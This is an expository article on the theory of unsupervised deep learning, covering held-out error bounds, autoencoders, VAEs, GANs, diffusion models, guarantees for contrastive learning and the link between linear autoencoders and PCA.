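# What deep networks learn from unlabelled data: theory and evidence on autoencoders and generative models

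## Background: learning with and without labels

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data without labels, such as photographs without captions or recordings without transcripts. In deep learning the model is a neural network, a function composed of many simple layers whose numerical weights an optimisation procedure adjusts to fit the data. Some people want the trained network to generate new samples that resemble the data. Others want it to produce a code for each data point, a vector that a later task such as classification can use in place of the raw data. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, treat these goals as halves of one problem, which is to learn the distribution of the data and then transform it into a compact, structured representation. In practice, a network can do well at one half and badly at the other.

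### Supervised learning and the held-out test

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, and training adjusts a network $h$ until $h(x)$ matches $y$ on most of the training examples. The user cares about the true error $R$, the probability that the network mislabels a new example. We cannot compute $R$ because we do not know the distribution that produces the examples, but we can estimate $R$ by setting aside $n$ labelled examples before training and measuring the fraction $\hat R$ that the finished network mislabels.

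An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far $\hat R$ can stray from $R$. It applies to averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, and a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. In the two-sided form that *AutoSpec* (2024) gives,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 95% confidence. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that gets 800 of the 10,000 held-out examples wrong therefore has a true error between 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence. The calculation of $\varepsilon$ uses no information about the network, such as its number of weights or the reasons for its design.

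The margin is also wider than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, but a count of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, and *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) points out that intervals built for the binomial are tighter. With 800 mistakes in 10,000 examples, the margin falls to a little over half a percentage point.

The guarantee holds only if the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the network will later be used on, and played no part in producing the network. If a team tries 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best one, the simple calculation no longer holds. The usual fix is a union bound, which adds up the 1,000 separate chances of a misleading result; *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes it for finite sets of candidates. The margin then grows to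 2.3 percentage points, which is still useful. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out role among parts of one dataset, needs more care because the overlapping training sets make the separate results dependent, as Gorriz (2026) stresses in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*.

Error on the training examples has no such guarantee. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why. For any network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows that misleading datasets, on which the network's error is far from its true error, are rare. It does not identify them, so every training set could be misleading for the particular network that training produces from it. Classical theory addresses this by limiting the class of networks that training could have produced, and a standard bound on the difference between true and training error is of order $\sqrt{p/m}$, for $p$ weights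 and $m$ training examples. Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1.

The thesis also describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a random label. The same kind of network that generalises well from the correct labels fitted the random ones perfectly. The network can therefore memorise the training set, so something other than limited capacity must explain why it generalises when the labels are real. A held-out test predicts performance on unseen data very well, but it doesn't explain why the network generalises, because it only measures how well it does so.

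That puzzle is still only partly solved. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they still call present understanding "primitive". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges worst-case guarantees to be often too coarse for deep learning practice. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) finds that bounds based on the size of the weights are generally vacuous, though some bounds from information theory are not. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives tight guarantees for fully connected networks whose learned features meet conditions that can be checked. Theory therefore explains why deep networks work more fully for supervised learning than for unsupervised learning, but the difference is only one of degree.

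The sharper difference is in what the held-out test measures. Users want a low classification error, but hardly anyone wants a low reconstruction error for its own sake. Hoeffding's inequality also applies without labels. If a reconstruction error is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over 10,000 held-out images, the average is again within 0.0136 of its true value.

### Learning codes

An autoencoder consists of two networks that train together. The encoder $f$ maps a data point to its code and the decoder $g$ maps the code back to data. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, write the most common objective as

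$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - g(f(x_i)) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the unlabelled data points, each a list of $d$ numbers; $f(x_i)$ is the code of $x_i$, a list of $k$ numbers; $g(f(x_i))$ is the reconstruction; and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of $x_i$ and those of its reconstruction. Usually $k$ is smaller than $d$, which forces the encoder to compress. If $k$ were as large as $d$ and nothing else constrained the networks, both could pass their input through unchanged and reach a loss of zero without learning anything.

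Another way to rule out copying is to damage the input and ask for the original back:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - g(f(\tilde x_i)) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the damaged version of $x_i$. For a denoising autoencoder, we add random noise to the input. For a masked autoencoder, we remove part of the input, such as a set of image patches, and many versions count the error only on the missing part. To fill in a missing patch, the network has to use some regularities in the data, such as that edges tend to continue.

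The main alternative to reconstruction is the joint-embedding method, which has no decoder. It trains an encoder to give similar codes to two related views of one input, such as two crops of the same photograph. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every input the same code, so every such method needs a way to prevent this collapse. Contrastive methods push apart the codes of unrelated inputs. Non-contrastive methods use other means that don't require unrelated pairs, for instance a penalty on codes that vary too little across the dataset. The choice of views matters a great deal because it amounts to a human judgement about which differences between images are irrelevant.

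### Distances between distributions

A generative model is trained to approximate a distribution, so judging it requires a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here $P$ is the distribution of the data and $Q$ is that of the model's samples, with densities $p$ and $q$ where these exist. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) compare the usual measures in *Wasserstein GAN*.

The total variation distance is the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any event $A$:

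$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

The total variation distance between two distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same outcome. If the distance between the real and generated distributions is 0.1, and a single sample is equally likely to come from either, no test can identify its source correctly more than 55% of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over real data, of the log ratio between the true density and the model's:

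$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model is not symmetric. It is infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where real data occur, but it can stay modest even if a fair share of the model's samples look nothing like real data. Training by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to give the observed data the highest possible density, amounts to minimising this divergence once the dataset is large. The likelihood alone is not enough to calculate the divergence, because the calculation also requires the entropy of the data, a measure of their unpredictability, and nobody knows the entropy of photographs.

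The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape one into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

Each $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution over pairs $(x,y)$ in which $x$ follows $P$ and $y$ follows $Q$. The infimum is the lowest average distance between paired points over all such plans.

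These measures can give very different values for the same pair of distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues take $P$ to be uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane and $Q$ to be uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, but for every nonzero shift the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, because the two segments share no points. On a bounded space, if the KL divergence shrinks to zero, so does the total variation, and therefore so does the Wasserstein distance. The example shows that the Wasserstein distance can shrink to zero while the other two do not. A claim that a model has learned the distribution therefore means little unless it specifies the distance.

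### Models that generate

A plain autoencoder defines no distribution, since nothing in its objective determines which codes to feed the decoder to obtain a fresh sample. The variational autoencoder of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, supplies what is missing. Its training maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log p_\theta(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

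averaged over the data. In this formula $x$ is a data point and $z$ a code; $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights and $\phi$ for the encoder's. The prior $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution over codes, normally a standard Gaussian, and generating a sample means drawing $z$ from it and decoding. The encoder outputs a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder outputs a density $p_\theta(x|z)$ over data. Finally, $p_\theta(x)$ is the density that the whole model gives to $x$ once one averages over all possible codes, an average that is too expensive to compute.

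The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and with a Gaussian decoder of fixed width it is the squared error again, up to a scale and a constant. The second term penalises the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior. The bound is below the model's true log density by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the correct distribution over codes given $x$, so it never overestimates that density.

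A generative adversarial network (GAN) dispenses with densities. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

The generator $G$ turns a random code $z$, drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real data point $x$ from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ or a generated sample, and estimates the probability that the input is real. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the expression and adjusting $G$ to lower it. The basic design has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to find the code of an existing photograph.

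Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best possible discriminator, the GAN objective reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$ only when the generator's distribution equals that of the data. The proof allows the generator and discriminator to be any functions and adjusts the generator's distribution directly, whereas real training adjusts the weights of networks of limited size. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the method by its performance and acknowledge a "lack of theoretical guarantees" for the networks used in practice.

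Diffusion models came to prominence later, and Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, calls them the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art systems. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the standard recipe. Take a clean image $x_0$, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

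The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule from nearly 1, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0, where almost only noise remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step, and learns to predict the noise:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 .$$

The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and working back through the steps. Each step subtracts a small multiple of the predicted noise and scales the result up slightly, and every step except the last then adds fresh noise. The mixing formula can be solved for $x_0$ given $x_t$ and the noise, so predicting the noise is the same task as predicting the clean image, as *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) also notes. A diffusion model is in this sense a denoising autoencoder that works at many noise levels.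 The best possible noise prediction also equals the score multiplied by a known factor. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noised data, and it points towards more probable images.

### Putting a code to use

Researchers usually judge a code by testing it on a downstream task that has labels. A linear probe freezes the encoder $f$ and trains only a linear classifier on top. The classifier gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$, with learned weights $w_c$ and offset $b_c$, and picks the class with the highest score. Because the classifier is weak, high accuracy means that the label was already easy to read from the code. Fine-tuning starts from the same encoder but also trains its weights on the labelled examples. It usually gives better accuracy, but the result is weaker evidence about the original code, since training may have changed it substantially.

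Esser and colleagues give a small example of the frozen kind. They use points in three dimensions on two intersecting discs, one disc per class, with 15 labelled points and between 10 and 1,000 unlabelled ones. A classifier trained directly on the 15 labelled points reached about 70% accuracy. As the unlabelled data grew, codes from kernel principal component analysis, an older compression method, became no more informative, while linear classification on codes from VICReg, a joint-embedding method, steadily improved. One of the two versions of VICReg produced its related views by rotating each point within its own disc, which requires knowing the point's class, so part of that version's gain came indirectly from the labels.

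With labels for the downstream task, the held-out guarantee again applies in full to the combined encoder and classifier, but only for that task on that distribution. For any other use, we can judge the network only by its training objective, and even two closely related objectives can rank models differently. Ho and colleagues trained the same diffusion architecture on the true variational bound and on the simplified loss above. The model trained on the true bound compressed test images slightly better, needing at most 3.70 bits per colour value against 3.75, but it generated much worse images. Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares features of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 13.51 against 3.17. It therefore remains unclear what we can conclude about what a network has learned when it attains a low value of its objective, even on fresh data.

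## What a guarantee for unsupervised learning would have to say

Users of unsupervised learning have at least three different goals, and each requires a low training loss to guarantee something different. In distribution learning, the goal is a model whose samples follow nearly the same distribution as the data. In structure finding, it is a description that a person can interpret, such as a division of cells into types. In code learning, it is an encoder whose output makes later classification easier, usually by reducing the number of labelled examples needed.

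A method can reach one of these goals and miss the others. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most, but it gives no distribution to sample from. A basic GAN produces samples but has no encoder. Structure finding is often a special case of code learning, because many of the questions a scientist hopes to answer from the structure, such as what type a cell is, are classification questions. The relation between distribution learning and code learning is harder to state. People easily confuse the two because a variational autoencoder produces both a distribution and an encoder in one training run.

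### From a fitted distribution to a useful code

In his lecture slides *Theory for representation learning*, Arora (2019) calls it unclear why a high likelihood should be enough for good codes, and points to an argument he had worked out with Andrej Risteski. The argument starts from a favourable case in which each data point $x$ is generated from a randomly drawn hidden vector $z$ and has the label $C(z)$, where $C$ is an unknown binary rule. The ideal code for $x$ would be $z$ itself. Since $z$ is hidden, the natural substitute is a draw from the posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution over hidden vectors given $x$. In practice we have only an approximation $q(z|x)$, such as the output of a variational autoencoder's encoder.

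The claim is that if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right) \le 2\varepsilon^2,$$

then replacing a draw from $p$ with a draw from $q$ changes the answer of any classifier with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The proof needs two standard facts. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)} \le \varepsilon .$$

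The total variation distance is also the smallest possible probability that two paired draws, one from each distribution, differ. We can therefore pair the draws so that they are equal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and when they are equal, every classifier assigns both the same label.

The pairing matters because, if the posterior for a blurred photograph is split evenly between cats and dogs, two independent draws disagree half of the time even when $q$ is exact. For independent draws, the inequality still implies that codes from $q$ have an error rate at most $\varepsilon$ above that of codes from $p$.

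For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the divergence may be at most $2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$ nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). At 2 nats Pinsker's bound reaches 1 and so gives no guarantee. A variational autoencoder's evidence lower bound would therefore have to be within 0.0002 nats of the model's log density on a typical data point, because the divergence is the gap between the two. For scale, the difference of 0.05 bits per colour value between Ho and colleagues' two diffusion models adds up to about 106 nats over a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

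Even that accuracy would be relative to the fitted model's posterior, which may differ from the true posterior. A decoder powerful enough to generate the data without using the code can match the distribution perfectly while the code carries no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. Even when the model is correct, its posterior can be hard to compute. *Provable benefits of representation learning* (Arora and Risteski, 2017) gives the example of topic models, which treat a document as a mixture of a few topics. Known algorithms learn the topics in polynomial time under realistic assumptions, but without assumptions on the topics, finding which ones a document contains can be #P-hard, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely.

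The constant in the claim cannot be improved in general. If $z$ is a fair coin that $x$ reveals nothing about, and $q$ gives heads a probability of 0.51, the divergence is 0.0002 nats and the total variation distance is exactly 1%. But a small divergence is sufficient for good codes, not necessary. Suppose that $z$ has one coordinate that determines the label and another that records the lighting. If $q$ gets the label coordinate right but centres the lighting coordinate ten standard deviations from its true mean, the divergence is 50 nats and classification is unaffected. So a guarantee that relies on an accurate posterior is fragile, but an inaccurate posterior doesn't always make the codes poor, because whether an error does harm depends on the task.

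### Why a guarantee has to name its tasks

A guarantee for unsupervised learning should be about how easily a simple classifier can use the information in the code. This varies from task to task, so the guarantee has to specify the task. Requiring the code to keep all the information in the input would avoid that choice, but any invertible code meets this requirement. A reversible cipher that scrambles photographs, for example, loses no information, but a linear probe on the scrambled photographs would be close to useless.

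A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 limits how many ways a linear classifier can divide a set of examples using any single code. If an encoder represents each of 1,000 photographs by 100 numbers, a linear classifier can reproduce without error fewer than one in $10^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ ways to divide the photographs into two classes, whatever the encoder. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, and nobody would want to learn them. However, we cannot determine from the unlabelled photographs alone which divisions people care about. We could label the same faces by smile or by hair colour, and a learner that sees only the faces would return the same code in both cases.

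Arora describes a "dream result" in which an encoder trained without labels does nearly as well on later tasks as the best encoder in the same class of networks. He notes that this is impossible for arbitrary tasks and arbitrary classes of functions. A useful guarantee therefore needs either a stated set of tasks or an assumption that connects the data distribution to the labels. In supervised learning, the labelled examples already define the task.

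### Two attempts at a definition

Hazan and Ma (2016), in *A Non-generative Framework and Convex Relaxations for Unsupervised Learning*, try to serve every task at once. They model their framework on PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), the standard theory of supervised learning, which requires a learner to come close to the best predictor in a fixed class, with high probability and whatever the data distribution. Their version starts from a class $\mathcal H$ of encoder–decoder pairs and a reconstruction loss. The data are learnable with code length $k$ and bias $\gamma$ if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some algorithm returns a pair $(f,g)$ that with probability at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

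$$\mathrm{loss}(f,g) \le \min_{(f',g')\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{loss}(f',g') + \varepsilon + \gamma ,$$

and if each code $f(x)$ takes at most $k$ bits. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and the dimension of the data. The returned pair need not belong to $\mathcal H$, and this freedom lets efficient algorithms compete with classes that are intractable to optimise over directly. Hazan and Ma prove that principal component analysis meets the definition with no bias. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that competes with dictionary learning, which writes each data point as a combination of a few elements from a learned list. Deep autoencoders are well beyond these results.

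A short lemma connects the definition to later tasks. Suppose a predictor on raw data has average loss $\gamma_1$, its loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance an input moves, and the average reconstruction error is $\gamma_2$. Decoding the code and applying the same predictor then gives an average loss of at most $\gamma_1 + L\gamma_2$, because the decoded inputs are $\gamma_2$ away from the originals on average. The bound limits how much the code can hurt prediction, but it does not show that the code helps. The predictor has to undo the compression and then solve the original problem, so it needs as many labels as before.

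Hazan and Ma credit Arora with observing that preserving information for all classifiers requires lossless compression. Arora and Risteski use this as an objection, because the Lempel–Ziv algorithms, which underlie the ZIP format, are lossless but produce poor codes for classification. In some settings, a good code should discard the noisy part of the input.

Their own definition assumes that a hidden vector $z$ and random noise $r$ produce the data through $x = g(z,r)$. An encoder $f$ is $(\gamma,\beta)$-valid if, with probability at least $\beta$,

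$$\lVert f(x) - z\rVert \le (1-\gamma)\lVert z\rVert ,$$

with both constants close to 1. The tasks are those in which the label is a smooth function $C$ of $z$. If the output of $C$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in $z$, then using $f(x)$ in place of $z$ alters the output by at most $(1-\gamma)\alpha\lVert z\rVert$, again with probability at least $\beta$. Such an encoder can exist only if the data nearly determine $z$, so the blurred cat or dog is rare by assumption. If the encoder succeeds 99% of the time, then for at least 90% of data points, at least 90% of the posterior lies close to the code.

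Arora and Risteski use film preferences to show that this definition allows a real gain. Each user likes $s$ genres and rates $T$ films out of $M$. A simple encoder recovers the user's weights for the genres once $T$ is of order $\lambda^2 s^2\log M$, where $\lambda$ is larger when genres are harder to tell apart. Comparing users directly by their films, as a nearest-neighbour method does, takes more than $\sqrt M$ ratings per user. With a million films, $\sqrt M$ is 1,000 and $\ln M$ is about 14, though the factor $\lambda^2 s^2$ reduces the advantage. The gain depends on assuming that such a model produced the data and that the labels depend smoothly on its hidden vector, which is hard to check for photographs.

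### Error bounds for contrastive learning

Contrastive methods suggest a different kind of assumption, because the choice of related views already contains information about which inputs belong together. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the world consists of latent classes, such as dogs or trees. A related pair $(x,x^+)$ consists of two independent draws from one random class, and an unrelated example $x^-$ comes from another random class, which may happen to be the same one. The encoder minimises

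$$L_{\text{un}}(f) = \mathbb E\left[\ell\left(f(x)\cdot\left(f(x^+)-f(x^-)\right)\right)\right],\qquad \ell(v)=\log_2(1+e^{-v}).$$

The later tasks are to tell apart two random classes from the same collection. Let $L_{\text{sup}}(f)$ be the average logistic loss on these tasks of a linear classifier that compares $f(x)$ with the mean code of each class, and let $\tau$ be the probability that two random classes coincide. Then

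$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \le \frac{L_{\text{un}}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The proof replaces $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ with the mean codes of their classes. Because $\ell$ is convex, this cannot increase the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. With probability $\tau$ the two classes are the same, the means cancel, and the loss is $\ell(0)=1$. Otherwise the loss is that of the mean classifier on a two-class task. Hence $L_{\text{un}} \ge \tau + (1-\tau)L_{\text{sup}}$, and rearranging gives the bound. With 100 equally common classes, $\tau = 0.01$, and a contrastive loss of 0.2 guarantees an average classification loss of at most 0.192. Since every mistake has a loss of at least 1, the error rate on these tasks is at most about 19%.

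The bound is useful only if the contrastive loss is small, and the loss can be large even when a good encoder is available. Arora and colleagues construct a case with two encoders. The first separates the classes perfectly along one direction but has a large, irrelevant component in another. The second maps every input to zero. The irrelevant component inflates the first encoder's inner products, so the second has a lower contrastive loss and training selects it.

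The assumption that the two images in a pair are drawn independently from the same class is also unrealistic. Real methods pair two crops of one photograph, which have far more in common than two independent photographs of dogs. In their controlled experiments, Arora and colleagues drew each pair from the same labelled class, so the assumption held by construction.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, remove it. They imagine a graph whose points are all possible augmented images, meaning crops, recolourings and similar alterations of every photograph in the population. The weight of the edge between two points is the probability that one photograph gives rise to both. Two very different French bulldogs may share no augmentation, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. For this setting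 they propose the loss

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb E\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb E\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right],$$

whose minimisers are, up to rescaling and a linear map, the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised adjacency matrix. If the graph consists of nearly separate clusters, these eigenvectors reveal which cluster a point belongs to, and a linear probe can read this off.

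Two numbers link the graph to the labels. The first, $\alpha$, is the smallest error any classifier could achieve when predicting the label from an augmented image, and it is small when augmentations of different classes rarely coincide. The second, $\rho$, measures how well connected the clusters are. However we cut the graph into $m+1$ parts, at least one part sends a fraction $\rho$ or more of its edge weight outside. Suppose the code has more than $2m$ dimensions and at least twice as many dimensions as there are classes, and the network can express a minimiser of the loss. Then the linear probe's error is at most $\alpha/\rho^2$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $\rho = 0.01$, that ratio is 1%. HaoChen and colleagues prove that suitable values arise for some idealised mixtures of distributions when the augmentation is Gaussian noise. For photographs,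 they only argue that such values are plausible.

### When the views do not overlap

If no two photographs share an augmentation, each photograph is a separate component of the graph, so $\rho$ is zero for any code of reasonable size and the bound is infinite. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, prove that no better analysis of the loss alone can help in this case. For any encoder there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose codes give nearly chance accuracy, as long as the code is small relative to the number of inputs. They construct it by shuffling which input receives which code. The loss favours keeping different inputs apart, and with disjoint augmentations it does not depend on which inputs are neighbours.

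In a toy example from Saunshi and colleagues, the inputs are made of values $\pm1$, and the label depends only on the first few. The augmentation shrinks all the other values by a random factor, so the signs still identify the original input. Two encoders attain the same loss of 4.939, one with 100% accuracy and the other with 50%. A small nonlinear network trained with the Adam optimiser reached a loss of 5.039 and an accuracy of 74.1%, whereas a linear encoder had a higher loss of 5.134 but an accuracy of 99.5%. Saunshi and colleagues can prove a guarantee for the linear encoder, but it relies on the encoder's inductive bias as well as the loss, because a linear map is too limited to represent the shuffled solution.

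Saunshi and colleagues tested whether real augmentations overlap by training a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class an augmented version came from. It succeeded more than 99.5% of the time, and they conclude that practice may be close to the disjoint case. This is limited evidence against overlap, because HaoChen and colleagues need it only in the whole population of possible photographs and expect almost none within a finite dataset. In a more informative experiment, Saunshi and colleagues found that the usefulness of the codes depended on the architecture, even with the same data and augmentations. When they added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image to force the augmentations apart, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a very low contrastive loss with nearly chance accuracy, while a convolutional ResNet-18 continued to classify well.

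More recent results have the same limit. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves, without assumptions about architecture, data or augmentations, that the label-free loss approximates a supervised one. But its bound on classification error depends on the geometry of the learned code, including how tightly classes cluster, which nobody can measure without labels.

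Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, make the dependence on the task explicit. For a balanced task with labels $Y=\pm1$, let $\eta(x)$ be the expected label given the view $x$. The captured energy $B$ is the squared length of the part of $\eta$ that a linear combination of the code's coordinates can express. It lies between 0 and 1. If the $r$ coordinates have mean zero and unit variance and are uncorrelated, then a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, estimated from $m$ labelled examples per class, has an expected error of at most

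$$1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

With $r=64$ and $B=0.95$, the bound is about 11% for 1,000 examples per class, but it is better than guessing only when there are at least about 140. It is therefore a loose guarantee for learning from a handful of labels.

The same analysis shows which tasks an idealised joint-embedding method can support. The best code of dimension $r$ spans the $r$ functions of the input that are most predictable from one view to the other. If the augmentations alter colours at random, a smile remains predictable but hair colour may not, so the code may be useful for detecting smiles but not for classifying hair colour. The result requires the last function kept to be strictly more predictable than the first one dropped. When augmentations are disjoint, every function of the photograph's identity is perfectly predictable, so this condition fails and many different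 codes satisfy the objective equally well. Esser and colleagues listed how to guarantee the predictive performance of such models as an open question in 2025.

### The case for generative training

Training on labels avoids these difficulties only for the task that the labels define. Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, argue that for codes meant to serve other tasks, generative models have the greater potential. They measure the incentive to learn a new feature $f_k$ by the information it adds about the label $Y$ once the network has learned the earlier features. These increments add up to the total information that the features carry about the label, so

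$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(Y; f_i \mid f_1,\dots,f_{i-1}) = I(Y; f_1,\dots,f_k) \le H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels. With 1,000 equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is about 10 bits. If the network is to learn 1,000 features, at least one of them adds no more than 0.01 bits, and more training images do not raise this limit. The argument fits an observation in Arora's slides that networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, yield good codes for unrelated tasks, whereas training on two classes gives abysmal ones.

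A GAN's discriminator predicts a label $y$, real or generated, that has only one bit of entropy. But the generator keeps changing its samples. If it has matched the data on every feature learned so far, the discriminator can only guess, and a new feature $f_k$ adds at least $1 - H(y|f_k)$ bits. This gain is positive whenever real and generated samples differ in $f_k$, regardless of what the discriminator has learned before, so the total incentive has no fixed cap.

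The argument assumes that the information a feature adds determines how easily a network learns it, and that the generator catches up after every step. Even if both assumptions hold, training rewards the discriminator as much for learning camera noise as for learning the shape of an animal. An uncapped incentive therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned features will be useful for any particular task.

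Song and colleagues tested the idea on images of two random handwritten digits side by side. They trained a convolutional network to name the left digit, then used its features in a linear classifier to recognise the right digit. The classifier was correct 67.93% of the time, down from 84.31% with features from the same network before training. Naming the left digit did not require information about the right one, so the test shows how narrow label-trained features can be in a case designed to expose this. Unsupervised training raised accuracy from 82.27% to 90.38% for a GAN, from 84.97% to 91.37% for a Wasserstein GAN, and from 82.18% to 89.95% for an ordinary autoencoder. The autoencoder has no discriminator, so the argument about renewed incentives does not apply to it, yet its features were almost as good as those of the GANs.

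## What autoencoders are proved to learn

An ordinary autoencoder has no discriminator, so what it learns must come from its reconstruction loss and the networks themselves. Theory fully describes the result of minimising that loss only when the encoder and decoder are both linear.

### Linear autoencoders find the principal subspace

A linear autoencoder computes the code $W_1x$ and the reconstruction $W_2W_1x$. Here $W_1$ is a $k\times d$ matrix of encoder weights, $W_2$ is a $d\times k$ matrix of decoder weights, and $k$ is smaller than $d$. If we first subtract the mean from the data, the loss is

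$$L(W_1,W_2)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-W_2W_1x_i\rVert^2 .$$

Every reconstruction lies in the subspace that the $k$ columns of $W_2$ span. The point of a subspace closest to $x_i$ is the orthogonal projection $Px_i$, so for a given decoder no encoder can do better than to make $W_2W_1$ equal to $P$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\lVert x_i\rVert^2=\lVert Px_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_i-Px_i\rVert^2$, and the best subspace is therefore the one whose projection retains the most variance. Let $u_1,\dots,u_d$ be the principal directions of the data, which are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and let $\sigma_1^2>\dots>\sigma_d^2$ be the variances along them. The retained variance is

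$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2\,\lVert Pu_j\rVert^2 .$$

Each $\lVert Pu_j\rVert^2$ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to $k$. The weighted sum $\sum_j \sigma_j^2\lVert Pu_j\rVert^2$ is therefore largest when the first $k$ of them equal 1 and the others equal 0. So the best subspace is the span of $u_1,\dots,u_k$, which is the same subspace that principal component analysis finds. The remaining loss is $\sigma_{k+1}^2+\dots+\sigma_d^2$.

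This locates the minimum, but training might still get stuck elsewhere because the loss is not jointly convex in the two matrices. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that there are no other local minima. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, typically one where the network has learned the wrong $k$ principal directions. Suppose its subspace contains $u_j$ but omits $u_i$, which has more variance. Tilting $u_j$ towards $u_i by an angle $\theta$ changes the variance retained in that dimension from $\sigma_j^2$ to $\sigma_j^2\cos^2\theta+\sigma_i^2\sin^2\theta$. This is larger even for a tiny tilt, so the loss can always be reduced from such a point.

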